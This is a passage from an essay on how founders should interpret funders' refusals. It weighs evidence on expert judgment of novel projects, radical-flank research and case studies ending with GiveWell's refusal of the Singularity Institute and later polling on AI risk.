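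Aaronson thought the book overemphasised incentives. In his own struggles with bureaucracies, about two thirds of the problems were each due to one person who could have fixed the problem without making anyone worse off but chose not to. That is only his impression, but a founder who suspects that one obstinate official is behind a refusal can at least try someone else in the same organisation.

### The Bank of Japan

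Yudkowsky opened the book with the example of Japan's central bank. After reading economists' blogs, particularly Scott Sumner's, he concluded that the bank was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars. Its governors got no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody else had the power to change the policy. Investors couldn't profit from knowing about the mistake, because share prices already reflected it. So he wasn't surprised that such a costly error lasted for years.

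Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, set out the governors' incentives with invented scores. In Alexander's *Book Review* (2017), they are:

| Policy | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Tight money, the respectable choice | +10 | 0 |
| Loose money, the disreputable choice | +10 | −10 |

Suppose the economy has a 40% chance of booming under tight money and a 60% chance under loose money. A governor who cares only about these scores expects 4 points from tight money and 2 from loose money, so he chooses the policy more likely to fail. He would prefer loose money only if its chance of success were above 70%. A grantmaker who would be blamed for the failure of an unconventional project, but not of a conventional one, faces a similar choice.

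In 2013 the bank changed course under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to create far more money. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real GDP, its output adjusted for inflation, had been falling but then immediately grew by 2.3%, which he took as confirmation.

Matthew Barnett later checked the official figures and reported in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2% in 2013, but he saw no significant change in the trend afterwards. The bank also didn't achieve lasting inflation near its 2% target, at least until 2022. Barnett didn't think the bank had been wrong to create more money. Sumner replied that the new policy had boosted the economy, and that slower growth in the working-age population hid some of the benefit. But he thought "trillions of dollars" was excessive.

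Yudkowsky may well have been right that the bank should have loosened its policy, but the growth figures don't show that he had spotted a trillion-dollar mistake. His account of the governors' incentives is just as convincing if the mistake was small. Bad incentives can explain why an error lasts, but showing that there was an error takes separate evidence.

One reader made a more general version of this point in a comment under *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's final chapter. Yudkowsky's analysis helps estimate the chance that a good idea would go unused, but a founder needs to know the chance that an unused idea is good. That also depends on how many promising-looking ideas turn out to be good. If very few do, testing them could waste money even in a badly run field.

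If an organisation's incentives are so bad that it refuses good and bad projects equally often, its refusal doesn't change the founder's 20% estimate that the project is good. The estimate would rise only if the organisation refused good projects more often than bad ones.

Few organisations prefer their projects to fail. Lewis (2017) pointed out in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that even a drug company that only wants favourable results will get them more easily if the drug works. A funder that cares mainly about prestige would also prefer its projects to succeed. Its refusals are therefore probably weak evidence against a project, but a founder shouldn't ignore them altogether.

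### Finding inadequacy everywhere

Yudkowsky wrote at the start of *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* that "somehow, someone is going to horribly misuse all the advice," and predicted that some overconfident readers would use his terms as their next set of excuses. Elsewhere in the book he warned that a careless reader will find inadequacy wherever they look, whether or not it is there. Almost any institution has some bad incentive, so finding one does little to show that the institution is inadequate.

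Yudkowsky recommended testing cynical explanations against what people do. According to him, some American babies who needed intravenous feeding were dying of liver damage because hospitals gave them a formula with the wrong fats. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy a safer formula in Boston, which counts against the cynical explanation that the parents didn't care. A founder who thinks a funder cares only about prestige could look for obscure projects among its past grants. If there are several, the founder needs another explanation for the refusal.

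Critics also objected to arguing from successes. Alexander compared Yudkowsky's case to an investment book that tells everyone to buy stocks because Warren Buffett got rich that way. Modesty mostly helps people avoid mistakes, and nobody becomes famous for avoiding one. Alexander's father, for example, used to leave sales presentations for time-share holiday homes convinced that he should buy one. He eventually stopped trusting that feeling because nearly everyone who bought one regretted it.

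Lewis similarly argued that stories of mavericks who turned out to be right are at most half of the evidence, because mavericks have been wrong more often than right. He added that most crackpots also have an explanation for why the mainstream won't listen to them, so having one doesn't set a founder apart.

Yudkowsky did report some of his own errors. He had endorsed a theory about the causes of obesity that he later considered badly wrong, and a friend had won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster than he expected on certain measures. But people tend to remember their wins against experts better than their losses, and many of their disagreements are never tested. Yudkowsky's remedy was to bet on everything where the answer will become known. A founder could list every disagreement with an expert, with a probability and a date for checking it. After thirty entries, the founder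 would have a better idea of how their judgment compares with a funder's.

### When nobody else is working on it

Founders often present neglectedness, meaning how little money and work an approach already receives, as a point in their favour. The first person to work in an area can take the best opportunities. But an idea may also be neglected because people tried it or studied it carefully, then gave up. Failed projects often disappear without a published report, so they are usually harder to find than successful ones.

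Suppose 100 ideas look equally promising, but only 20 would work. People have already tried half of the good ideas and half of the bad ones. The 10 good ideas they tried are now running programmes, and they dropped the 40 bad ones. That leaves 90 ideas that nobody is working on, of which 10, or 11%, would work. If the founder could establish that nobody had ever tried a particular idea, its chance of working would be 10 in 50, or 20%. If the founder instead does a search that would uncover half of the failed attempts, and finds none, the chance is 10 in 70, or about 14%.

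A founder who estimated a 20% chance of success without considering why nobody else was working on the idea should use a lower figure until they have properly looked for the reason. If the organisation refused the project because it knew of an earlier failure, the founder should not count the refusal and the failure as separate evidence.

Yudkowsky's search for a treatment for his wife's severe winter depression shows how easily people can miss earlier attempts. A standard lightbox hadn't helped her, so he looked for studies of much brighter light and found none. He decided that researchers might never have tried it, and spent about $600 on 130 bulbs for their home. Her symptoms mostly went away. He later bought a used academic book on the condition for $6 and found no earlier attempt there either. After he published the story, a reader pointed out that someone had already tried very bright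 lights and written about it.

In that case it didn't matter much, because the test was cheap and the earlier attempt was encouraging. Before spending $1 million, a founder should search harder. A good first step is to ask the organisation that refused the project whether it has seen the idea before and what became of it, since funders see many proposals that never become public. People who worked in the field ten or twenty years ago may remember attempts, perhaps under a different name, that left no trace online. Charity registers can also reveal organisations that have closed.

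If the founder finds an earlier attempt, they next need to find out why it ended. If it ran out of money before it reached anyone, the estimate should hardly change. An idea that was once too expensive may also have become affordable, as very bright home lighting did when LED bulbs got cheaper. But if the earlier project reached 10,000 families and their lives didn't improve, the founder needs a specific reason to expect a different result.

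## How well experienced judges pick out unusual projects

The refusal rates in the last section were invented, and few organisations know their own. But researchers have checked the judgments of several kinds of expert against what happened later, including invention advisers, grant reviewers, journal editors and the judges of a business competition. This is hard because a refused project often ends for lack of money, so nobody learns whether it would have worked. Some of the most useful evidence comes from judges whose refusals didn't stop people from going ahead.

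### A Canadian service for inventors

The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo evaluated more than 13,000 ideas for new products between 1976 and 2000. An inventor filled in a questionnaire and paid a fee, about US$185 in 1995. Staff rated the idea against 37 criteria and advised the inventor whether to continue. Inventors had typically spent several thousand dollars by then, and they were free to ignore the advice.

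Thomas Åstebro, a management researcher, has studied the service with several colleagues. In *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, Åstebro and Koehler (2007) compared its forecasts for 559 ideas with what became of them. The staff ranked the ideas well by how likely they were to reach the market, but the probabilities implied by their ratings were much less reliable. These were too close to 0% or 100%, and on the whole too high. Åstebro and Koehler think the staff concentrated on the details of each idea and neglected how rarely new products reach the market, which is the usual fault of the inside view.

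One recommendation is to tie each rating to the success rate of past projects. If an organisation gives a project a 4% chance of success, the founder can ask what share of the projects it rated about this highly went on to work. The organisation may be right that the project is weaker than most it has seen but still be wrong about the 4%.

The service's staff weighed an idea's serious flaws against its strengths. In *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, Astebro and Elhedhli imitated this with a model that counts good and bad points separately. It correctly predicted 86% of outcomes for ideas that weren't used to build it. That is less impressive than it sounds if few of those ideas succeeded. *The Return to Independent Invention*, which covers 1,091 inventions, reports that only 7–9% reached the market. At that rate, always predicting failure would be right more than 90% of the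 time.

Someone who predicted that every invention in that sample would fail would have dismissed every big success. Of the 75 inventions that reached the market, 60% lost money, but six had returns above 1,400%. Those six were about one in 180 of all the inventions. An adviser can therefore be excellent at predicting failure and still be no help in finding the few projects that would pay for the rest.

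*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* reports that 29% of inventors kept spending money and 51% kept spending time after the service told them to stop. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, and people who had already spent a lot went on to spend more. Neither optimism nor past spending is evidence that an idea is good, so a founder who wants to continue after a refusal should check that they have a better reason.

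The inventors who did stop make the service look more accurate than it was, because an abandoned idea can't succeed. Suppose half the inventors with the lowest-rated ideas gave up, and 2% of those ideas reached the market. The success rate among inventors who carried on would be 4%, and if the abandoned ideas were no worse than the others, about 4% of all the lowest-rated ideas would have reached the market had nobody given up.

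Not all experienced judges do this well. Åstebro and Koehler cite a study by Zacharakis and Meyer in which 51 experienced venture capitalists judged early-stage companies. Their average accuracy was between 17% and 40%, while a simple model that gave every factor equal weight was right 60% of the time. Only one of the 51 did as well as the model. The Canadian staff followed a fixed procedure and compared each idea with a library of past reviews, which may be why they did better. So a founder should ask how an organisation reached its decision, as well as how many years of experience it has.

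### Scores for research grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has panels of scientists score proposals. It converts the scores to percentiles, where 0 is best, and mostly funds proposals from the best score down until the money runs out.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) followed 137,215 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants that the same panel considered in the same year, a score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 20% fewer citations to the resulting papers. To check whether reviewers were simply favouring well-known scientists, Li and Agha then compared applicants with similar publications, experience, past grants and institutions. The gap fell only to 15%, so the reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have got from a CV.

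Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. They argued that this was the range that mattered, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within it, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If you picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

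These results are compatible because citations vary so much from grant to grant. The median grant in Li and Agha's sample received 116 citations, the mean was 291 and the standard deviation was 574. An average difference of 15% is clear across 137,000 grants, but it is little help in predicting which of two grants will be cited more. The scores are therefore useful to an agency that awards thousands of grants a year, but they tell an applicant who has just missed the cut-off almost nothing about how their project would have turned out.

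Where the two analyses conflict, Li and Agha's is probably more reliable. They adjusted for the year of each grant, which Fang and colleagues couldn't do for citations. The economist Matt Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, also prefers Li and Agha's method because a few grants with enormous citation counts affect it less. But he concludes that the scores aren't very informative on either analysis. By his reading, a proposal with a top score is about twice as likely to lead to a one-in-a-thousand paper as one at the 10th percentile. He would have expected it to be about ten times as likely if reviewers were really accurate.

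Both analyses leave out the proposals that the NIH refused. A 2009 stimulus bill gave researchers a rare look at some of these, because the NIH spent $1.7 billion of it on projects it wouldn't normally have funded. Clancy describes a study by Park, Lee and Kim that compared these projects with ordinary grants. An ordinary grant had a 7% chance of producing a paper in the most-cited 5% from the two groups combined, and a stimulus grant had a 4% chance.

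The reviewers were right on average, but the projects they ranked too low to fund were still more than half as likely to produce a hit as those they ranked high enough. If the organisation in the running example judged projects no better than these reviewers did, and accepted one in five, its refusal would lower a founder's estimate only from 20% to about 17%. The right figure may be somewhat lower, because the NIH probably spent the stimulus money on the better proposals among those it would otherwise have refused.

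### Papers that journals turned down

Journals are easier to study because a rejected paper usually appears somewhere else. *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* reports that other journals later published 94% of 1,021 papers that the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie* had rejected after reviewing submissions in 2000.

Siler, Lee and Bero traced 1,008 papers submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals published 62 of them. On the whole the editors and reviewers chose sensibly, since the papers that editors rejected without review later got fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. But the journals rejected the 14 papers that became the most cited, 12 of them without review.

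This result is evidence against the idea that the journals were good at recognising exceptional papers, but it doesn't prove that gatekeepers are hostile to great work, as people often claim. Of the 1,008 papers, 808 were eventually published somewhere, and the journals accepted 62 of those. If they had chosen the 62 at random, they would have missed all of the top 14 about one time in three. If each of the 14 had been four times as likely to get in as the average paper, the journals would have missed them all less than one time in a hundred. The journals did accept the 15th, so the result looks a little less dramatic with a slightly different cut-off.

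Other journals seem to have done better. *Outcome of Manuscripts Rejected From Intensive Care Medicine* reports that only 13 of the journal's rejected papers received more than five citations in the following year, compared with 80 of its 110 published papers. But five citations is a much lower bar than being among the top 14 of 808. Both sets of results would follow if editors were good at recognising solid papers but missed the extraordinary ones.

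Citations are also a poor measure of whether a rejection was a mistake. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* lists several reasons why accepted and rejected papers are hard to compare. Rejected papers come out later, and authors prefer to cite prominent journals. Both effects make the editors look more accurate than they were. A rejected paper may also have improved because its authors used the reviewers' comments, which would make the editors look less accurate. A paper can attract many citations because it describes a useful method, without changing what anyone believes. Citations also don't measure how many patients got better, which is presumably what a medical funder cares about.

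Judges may not be trying to predict impact. Clancy describes a study of 167 papers that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. Reviewers' scores had no clear relationship with later citations, but the reviewers had mostly commented on whether the argument was sound, and only 6% of their criticisms were about the choice of topic. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the *British Medical Journal*, said that her journal might reject an excellent biotechnology paper because it wasn't relevant to clinicians. A founder whose proposal gets a low score should find out what the score was meant to measure.

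### A business-plan competition in Nigeria

*Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, by McKenzie and Sansone, avoids the problem with citations by measuring whether businesses survived, how much they sold and earned, and how many people they employed. In 2011 nearly 24,000 people entered YouWiN!, a Nigerian competition for entrepreneurs aged 40 or younger. A basic first round cut these to 6,000, of whom 4,517 submitted full business plans. The 1,200 winners received almost $50,000 each on average. The study followed losing applicants as well as winners.

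The judges were experts who knew the local business environment. They had training and a scoring template, and they spent 30 to 45 minutes on a typical plan without knowing who had written it. A second team in Britain re-scored 204 of the plans and gave almost the same average mark. The judges clearly thought some plans were much better than others, since their scores ran from 2 to 91 out of 100.

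Three years later, McKenzie and Sansone had data on more than 2,100 of the businesses. They analysed winners and losers separately because the grants had helped the winners. The judges' scores did not predict survival, sales or profits in either group. Winners with higher scores tended to have more employees, but this link weakened and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the size of the grant.

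One of the ten parts of the score, the mark for the applicant's ability to manage, did better. Among the losers, a higher mark went with better results on all four measures. A short test of abstract reasoning also correctly predicted, for 67% of the losers, whether they would be running a business, while a forecast that used no information about them was right for 59%. Machine-learning models with access to 566 pieces of information did no better on this than the test. If these results hold elsewhere, a funder who rejects an odd idea from a very capable founder may be giving too much weight to the plan.

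A funder who believes in long shots cares most about the few businesses that grow fastest. The judges' favourite tenth included only 13–16% of the businesses that ended up in the top tenth, compared with 10% for a random choice. Among the losers, the judges' favourites still earned about twice the total profits of a random selection, but among the winners they earned less than a random selection. Each comparison involves only about 20 businesses, so the exact figures could easily be due to luck.

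McKenzie and Sansone mention a smaller competition in Ghana where the judges' evaluations did have some predictive power, so judges are not always useless. The Nigerian study also provides little evidence about hopeless applications, because most of those had probably been rejected in the first round. But it does show that careful, impartial and consistent judging can still give a funder very little information, and that two judges who agree about a plan may both be wrong.

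### The penalty for novelty

None of the studies so far separates unusual projects from ordinary ones. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tried to do this by taking over part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. They received 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease, and recruited 142 of the school's researchers to judge them. Each judge scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Judges and applicants did not know each other's identities.

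To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. For each proposal, the researchers then worked out what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical papers. A proposal that combined a common disease with a method nobody had used on it would count as novel.

The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel, a gap of roughly one standard deviation of all the scores. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth, and at the low end a little more novelty raised a proposal's score. The 2.7-point estimate comes from the 689 scores for proposals from inside the university, for which the researchers could adjust for the applicant's record, the topic and features such as the proposal's length.

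Judges also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, with a gap of about one point between the closest and most distant judges. The researchers had assigned judges at random, so they could be confident that closeness to the field caused the lower scores. They attribute this to specialists noticing more of a proposal's problems. A founder who gets a low score from the leading specialist may want to ask how that person rated other proposals, because a 5 from someone who rarely gives more than 6 may be more encouraging than a 7 from a generous outsider.

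The novelty result is harder to interpret, since nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. Boudreau and colleagues favour the explanation that experts misjudge ideas that go beyond what they know well, but they admit they can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. They found that scores fall as novelty rises, but they didn't measure how any of the projects turned out, so they can't tell whether experts judge novel proposals less accurately.

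Boudreau and colleagues found that judges' scores were no more spread out for novel proposals than for conventional ones. One might expect more disagreement about novel projects if they have a wider range of possible results, with some judges excited by the upside and others put off by the risk. Given this finding, a founder shouldn't expect a promising long shot to divide a panel, and a funder who looks for split votes may not find many long shots that way.

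A founder can sometimes find out which explanation applies to their case by asking the reviewer to describe the project in a few sentences. If the reviewer describes something more familiar than what the founder proposed, the low score is weak evidence against the project. If the description is accurate and the reviewer can point to a flaw, the project's novelty is no reason to discount the criticism.

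### Spotting failures and ranking the best

The evidence only partly supports the view that experts can weed out bad proposals but can't rank the good ones. Many people who study peer review hold this view, and Fang and colleagues describe something like it as the general one. If it were fully correct, founders could take an early rejection seriously and disregard a late one.

The Canadian service and the medical journals fit the first half, since the ideas and papers they rated poorly did do worse on average. But Li and Agha found almost the reverse among funded NIH grants. The scores were most informative at the very top, where grants near the 0th percentile produced, on average, twice as many one-in-a-thousand papers as grants at the 10th. Grants at the 20th and 30th percentiles produced almost the same number. After Li and Agha allowed for the applicants' records, better scores also did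 not help the NIH avoid papers that hardly anyone cited.

McKenzie and Sansone also checked whether the Nigerian judges could at least identify the worst plans. The businesses with the lowest scores didn't do clearly worse than the rest.

Both studies cover projects that had already passed some selection. The NIH grants had all won funding, and the Nigerian plans came from the top quarter of applicants. The studies therefore can't show whether judges recognise hopeless projects, though it would be surprising if judges couldn't. Once the hopeless projects are gone, experts' rankings seem only slightly informative, and they aren't consistently more informative at the bottom than at the top.

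How far the project got therefore matters to a founder. Losing narrowly in a final round should hardly change the founder's estimate of the project, because the judges were choosing among projects they couldn't reliably tell apart. An early rejection is a worse sign on average, but it may follow a very quick look. Editors at *Science* turn away about 80% of submissions before any outside expert sees them, according to the University of Vermont. Editors at the three medical journals had rejected about 77% of all the papers without review at least once, and 86% of the 14 that became the most cited. A sample of 14 is too small for that difference to mean much, but the figures give no sign that exceptional projects are less likely to be rejected at a first look.

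## Projects refused because they are outside the Overton window

An organisation may think highly of a project and still turn it down because it is outside the Overton window. A founder who is refused for this reason learns how people would react to the project but very little about whether it would work.

### Unacceptable or unlikely to work

An idea that sounds embarrassing also tends to sound implausible, so it's easy to confuse the two. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Hero Licensing*, complained about this through an imaginary conversation set in 2010, when he was starting a Harry Potter story about rational thinking. By his account, the story became the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on a large fan-fiction site. In the dialogue, his younger self puts the chance of that much success at about 10%, while a character called Pat Modesto thinks even 0.1% would be extremely generous.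 The younger Yudkowsky replies that people can express disbelief in anything by picking a reference class that predicts failure and calling that the outside view.

Yudkowsky wrote both sides of the dialogue after the story had succeeded, so it's no surprise that Pat comes off badly. Pat's spluttering at the 10% figure is no evidence against the story, but Pat also asks whether Yudkowsky had ever written fan fiction or knew what its readers wanted, and those are fair questions for judging whether it would succeed.

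Unpopularity makes a project less likely to work if the project needs the approval of the people it offends. Legislators' disapproval can be enough to defeat a campaign for a new law, so a founder planning an unpopular campaign should allow for this when estimating its chance of success. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes a different kind of case, in which Katharine McCormick funded research that led to the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment shunned such work. Doctors' disapproval had no effect on how hormones act in the body, so it was weak evidence about whether the research would succeed.

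### Why people find an idea unacceptable

Some ideas are unacceptable because nobody has tested them, and good results can quickly make them respectable. David Baker was already a leader in protein design, but he had struggled to find lasting support for using machine learning, which was then unproven in the field. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, began making large grants to his laboratory in 2017. He won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

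Other ideas go against people's interests or taste. Homeowners may object to new flats in their street, and a donor who supports a pet shelter may find a charity for chickens ridiculous. Better evidence may not change their minds, but their objections aren't evidence that the project wouldn't help anyone.

People also reject some ideas because those ideas are wrong or harmful. A charity that replaced malaria drugs with homeopathic remedies would deserve its bad reputation, and being the first to fund it would only do harm. The argument for backing unacceptable ideas therefore applies only to those that are untested, threaten someone's interests or offend people's taste.

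Founders of harmful projects rarely think their projects are harmful, and may dismiss every criticism as prejudice. One check is to ask critics what result would change their minds. If they can name one, the founder may be able to test for it. If they say the project would hurt somebody, the founder should look into that, even when the critics have something to lose. For example, homeowners who fought new housing had an obvious interest in doing so, but many progressives also argued that looser building rules would push poorer tenants out. Whether they were right depends on what happens to rents and evictions, not on the homeowners' motives.

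### What the first money can do

When organisations avoid an idea to protect their reputation, they refuse good and bad versions of it alike. So an idea that everyone has been too embarrassed to try is like the untried ideas in the earlier example, which had a 20% chance of success, compared with 11% for neglected ideas in general.

Money may also do more in a neglected field. If every doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good, an extra $1 million would do about 70 times as much good in a field that spends $1 million a year as in one that spends $100 million. This may overstate the advantage of small fields, since the first $1 million can be too little to achieve anything, and whatever kept other funders away may also make the work harder. If the 4,000 units in the running example are already based on nobody else doing the work, the founder would count this advantage twice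 by raising the estimate for neglectedness.

Work outside the Overton window can be useful even if the project fails. It may shift what people will accept, as the public debate about charter schools did in Michigan. It can also produce a detailed proposal that is ready when opinion suddenly changes, though being ready may not be enough. After COVID-19, Coefficient Giving supported advocacy for better pandemic preparedness. Although the moment seemed exceptionally favourable and the campaign gained early momentum, the authorities never approved most of the proposed funding.

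A project may also make milder versions of the same idea look reasonable. Researchers have tested this in experiments on protest movements.

### Experiments on radical groups

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on how this flank affects moderates. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal-rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on farms, and others that it wanted to end all use of animals for food. The experiment varied the group's tactics separately, so that it either held peaceful marches or did things like blocking traffic and throwing animal blood over meat lorries. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

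In the first experiment, people who read about extreme tactics supported the moderate group more than people who read about peaceful ones, with average scores of 5.25 and 5.01 on a seven-point scale. In the second, 1,656 people read about climate groups, and the corresponding scores were 73 and 69 out of 100. Both differences are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. The effect seems to have come from contrast, since people who read about the extreme tactics saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more.

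In the first experiment, the radical group lost 0.95 points of support by using extreme tactics, about four times as much as the moderates gained.

For most founders the results on aims matter more, because an unconventional project usually has a radical aim and ordinary methods. Support for the animal-rights group was much lower when it wanted to end all use of animals (2.53) than when its aim was modest (4.46). But its radical aim did not significantly raise support for the moderate group, and the climate experiment gave the same result. These experiments don't support the hope that a strange proposal will make a milder one look sensible. That might still happen over years of public debate, which a survey taken a few minutes later can't measure.

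Simpson and colleagues pointed out that their design probably favoured the moderates, because people read about the two groups in quick succession. Later experiments have given mixed results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a much larger one, in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the group, for joining the movement and for climate policies, and more extreme protests reduced it more. The researchers found no sign that a moderate group benefited.

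An Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, reported in *They're going too far*, suggests one reason for the mixed results. A radical group's presence raised support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments, one about a British university's catering and one about fracking in the United States. Moderates gained support in the British experiment, while the main effect in the American one was that radicals lost support.

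Moderates sometimes benefit a little from having radicals around, but the evidence that radicals lose support is much stronger. A founder shouldn't count on helping moderates to justify a project that would otherwise be a poor use of money.

### Backlash and lost allies

Studies disagree about how far the damage spreads beyond the radicals. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which more extreme protests reduced support for the movement. In five of the six, support for the cause itself also fell. The French experiment points the same way. But Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, in which disruptive protests could turn people against the activists without reducing support for the wider movement. Simpson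 and colleagues found no damage to the wider cause either.

Experiments like these can't show what happens when opponents and journalists get involved. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* summarises research by Hendrik Meyer and colleagues on German news about two climate groups. Journalists usually connected Fridays for Future with its demands, but their coverage of the Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, was mostly about extremism and crime. Meyer thinks the blockades probably did more harm than good in Germany. The same article covers a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, who concluded that a radical group can help or hurt moderates, and that harm is more likely when the group uses violence.

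Most unconventional projects don't involve blocking roads, so a founder can't use these studies to estimate the size of a backlash. The founder's project could still damage others by association. If an established organisation funds it and donors are appalled, the organisation may lose money for all its other programmes. It may therefore have good reason to refuse a project its staff privately like. If the Austrian result applies more widely, it may also have good reason to criticise the project publicly. The founder could make it easier for the organisation to distance itself by using a separate name and not advertising the organisation's informal help.

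Backlash can also change the decision in the running example. At a belief of 8.6%, the project is worth 343 units, which is 143 more than the conventional use. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it provokes a backlash against everyone in the field. If that backlash would do more than 1,430 units of harm to the others, the expected harm exceeds 143 units and the conventional use is better. The founder can't estimate this harm well alone, and should ask the organisations that would suffer it which donors, officials or partners they might lose.

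### Housing reform and cage-free eggs

Three ideas that funders once avoided have since become prominent. People cite them because they became prominent, so they show how backing such an idea can succeed but not how often it does.

Open Philanthropy began funding housing reform in 2015 and was the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which wants cities to allow more homes. Earlier reformers had repeatedly lost to well-organised local opponents. When the first activists turned out to be more credible and influential than expected, Open Philanthropy gave more. In December 2024, New York City approved its largest zoning reform in 60 years. In October 2025, California's governor signed SB 79, which allows taller apartment buildings near major public transport stops.

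These reforms overcame opposition that had looked unbeatable, but they are only a step towards the aim of affordable homes. High rents had also given many voters their own reasons to want reform. Coefficient Giving says its funding helped sustain the movement, which is plausible, but it doesn't estimate how much would have changed without that funding.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began supporting work on farm animals in 2016. Most donors who cared about animals gave to pet shelters, and the largest farm-animal groups had budgets of only a few million dollars a year. Many of these groups focused on persuading people to eat differently. Open Philanthropy instead paid groups such as The Humane League and Mercy for Animals to campaign for companies to stop buying from the cruellest farms. Within a few years, more than 2,700 companies had promised to stop using eggs from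 caged hens. By the funder's own count, the campaigns improve the lives of more than 250 million birds a year.

Some of this might have happened without those grants. McDonald's had already promised, in September 2015, that its American and Canadian restaurants would switch to cage-free eggs within ten years. These promises also help hens only once companies keep them.

The egg campaigns had an advantage that the housing campaigners lacked. Farm animals were an odd cause for donors, but asking a restaurant chain to buy different eggs was quite a modest request. A founder choosing among unpopular projects should prefer one that is outside the Overton window for funders but acceptable to the people who have to act, because money can solve most of the problem.

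### The Singularity Institute

The best-known refusal of an AI risk project had little to do with the Overton window. The Singularity Institute, a small charity that Yudkowsky co-founded, worked on the danger that AI far more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) published the views of its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He thought the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the subject, but he thought the Institute was not a strong choice for donors.

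Karnofsky (2011) later asked the Institute's staff to list everything it was doing. The first item was an idea for an expert panel to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition. Someone worried about AI could still wonder why a donor should pay for that.

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Institute, which became the most upvoted article ever on the discussion site Less Wrong, according to the profile *Holden Karnofsky*. He had three main objections to its arguments:

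- The Institute hoped to work out how to give a very powerful AI safe goals. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, switching such a system on would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can learn from mistakes along the way.
- It had neglected a safer kind of AI that would work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. He thought this should be the default picture of advanced AI.
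- Its account of the future depended on too many specific assumptions. He put the chance that its distinction between safe and unsafe goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant at over 90%.

He also doubted the organisation itself, which had few impressive achievements or endorsements and few ways to find out whether its work was any good. Its supporters seemed to believe, without much evidence, that they were unusually rational. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become its executive director six months earlier, accepted much of this. He listed recent improvements and admitted that it had lacked a strategic plan until the previous September. In 2010 someone had stolen $118,000 before the Institute noticed.

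In the same critique, Karnofsky called reducing the risk of global catastrophes a promising cause, so he wasn't rejecting the Singularity Institute to spare GiveWell an embarrassing subject. He had studied the Institute's case, gave his reasons in detail and said what would change his mind, and he offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. A refusal like that should lower a founder's estimate of their project much more than a polite remark that it falls outside the funder's mandate.

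In 2016, when he was running Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he now considered risks from advanced AI much more important than he used to. The field was still tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budget of the Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at about $1 million. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, and $3.75 million over three years in 2017. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

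Some of Karnofsky's objections may have been right even though he changed his mind. His default picture of AI as a tool looks weaker now that developers have built agents that act for themselves, but his doubts about MIRI's research look stronger. MIRI's leaders said in 2020 that the research programme they had started in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 they put public communication and policy ahead of technical research.

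Meanwhile the idea has moved well inside the Overton window. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A politician can now raise the subject without much fear of ridicule. But public concern doesn't show that the danger is real, and it's hard to say how much of it is due to the Institute, because by 2026 people had also used AI themselves and read about its failures. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), which reports the same survey, mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents. The survey also found that 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own, which is closer to the Institute's warning.

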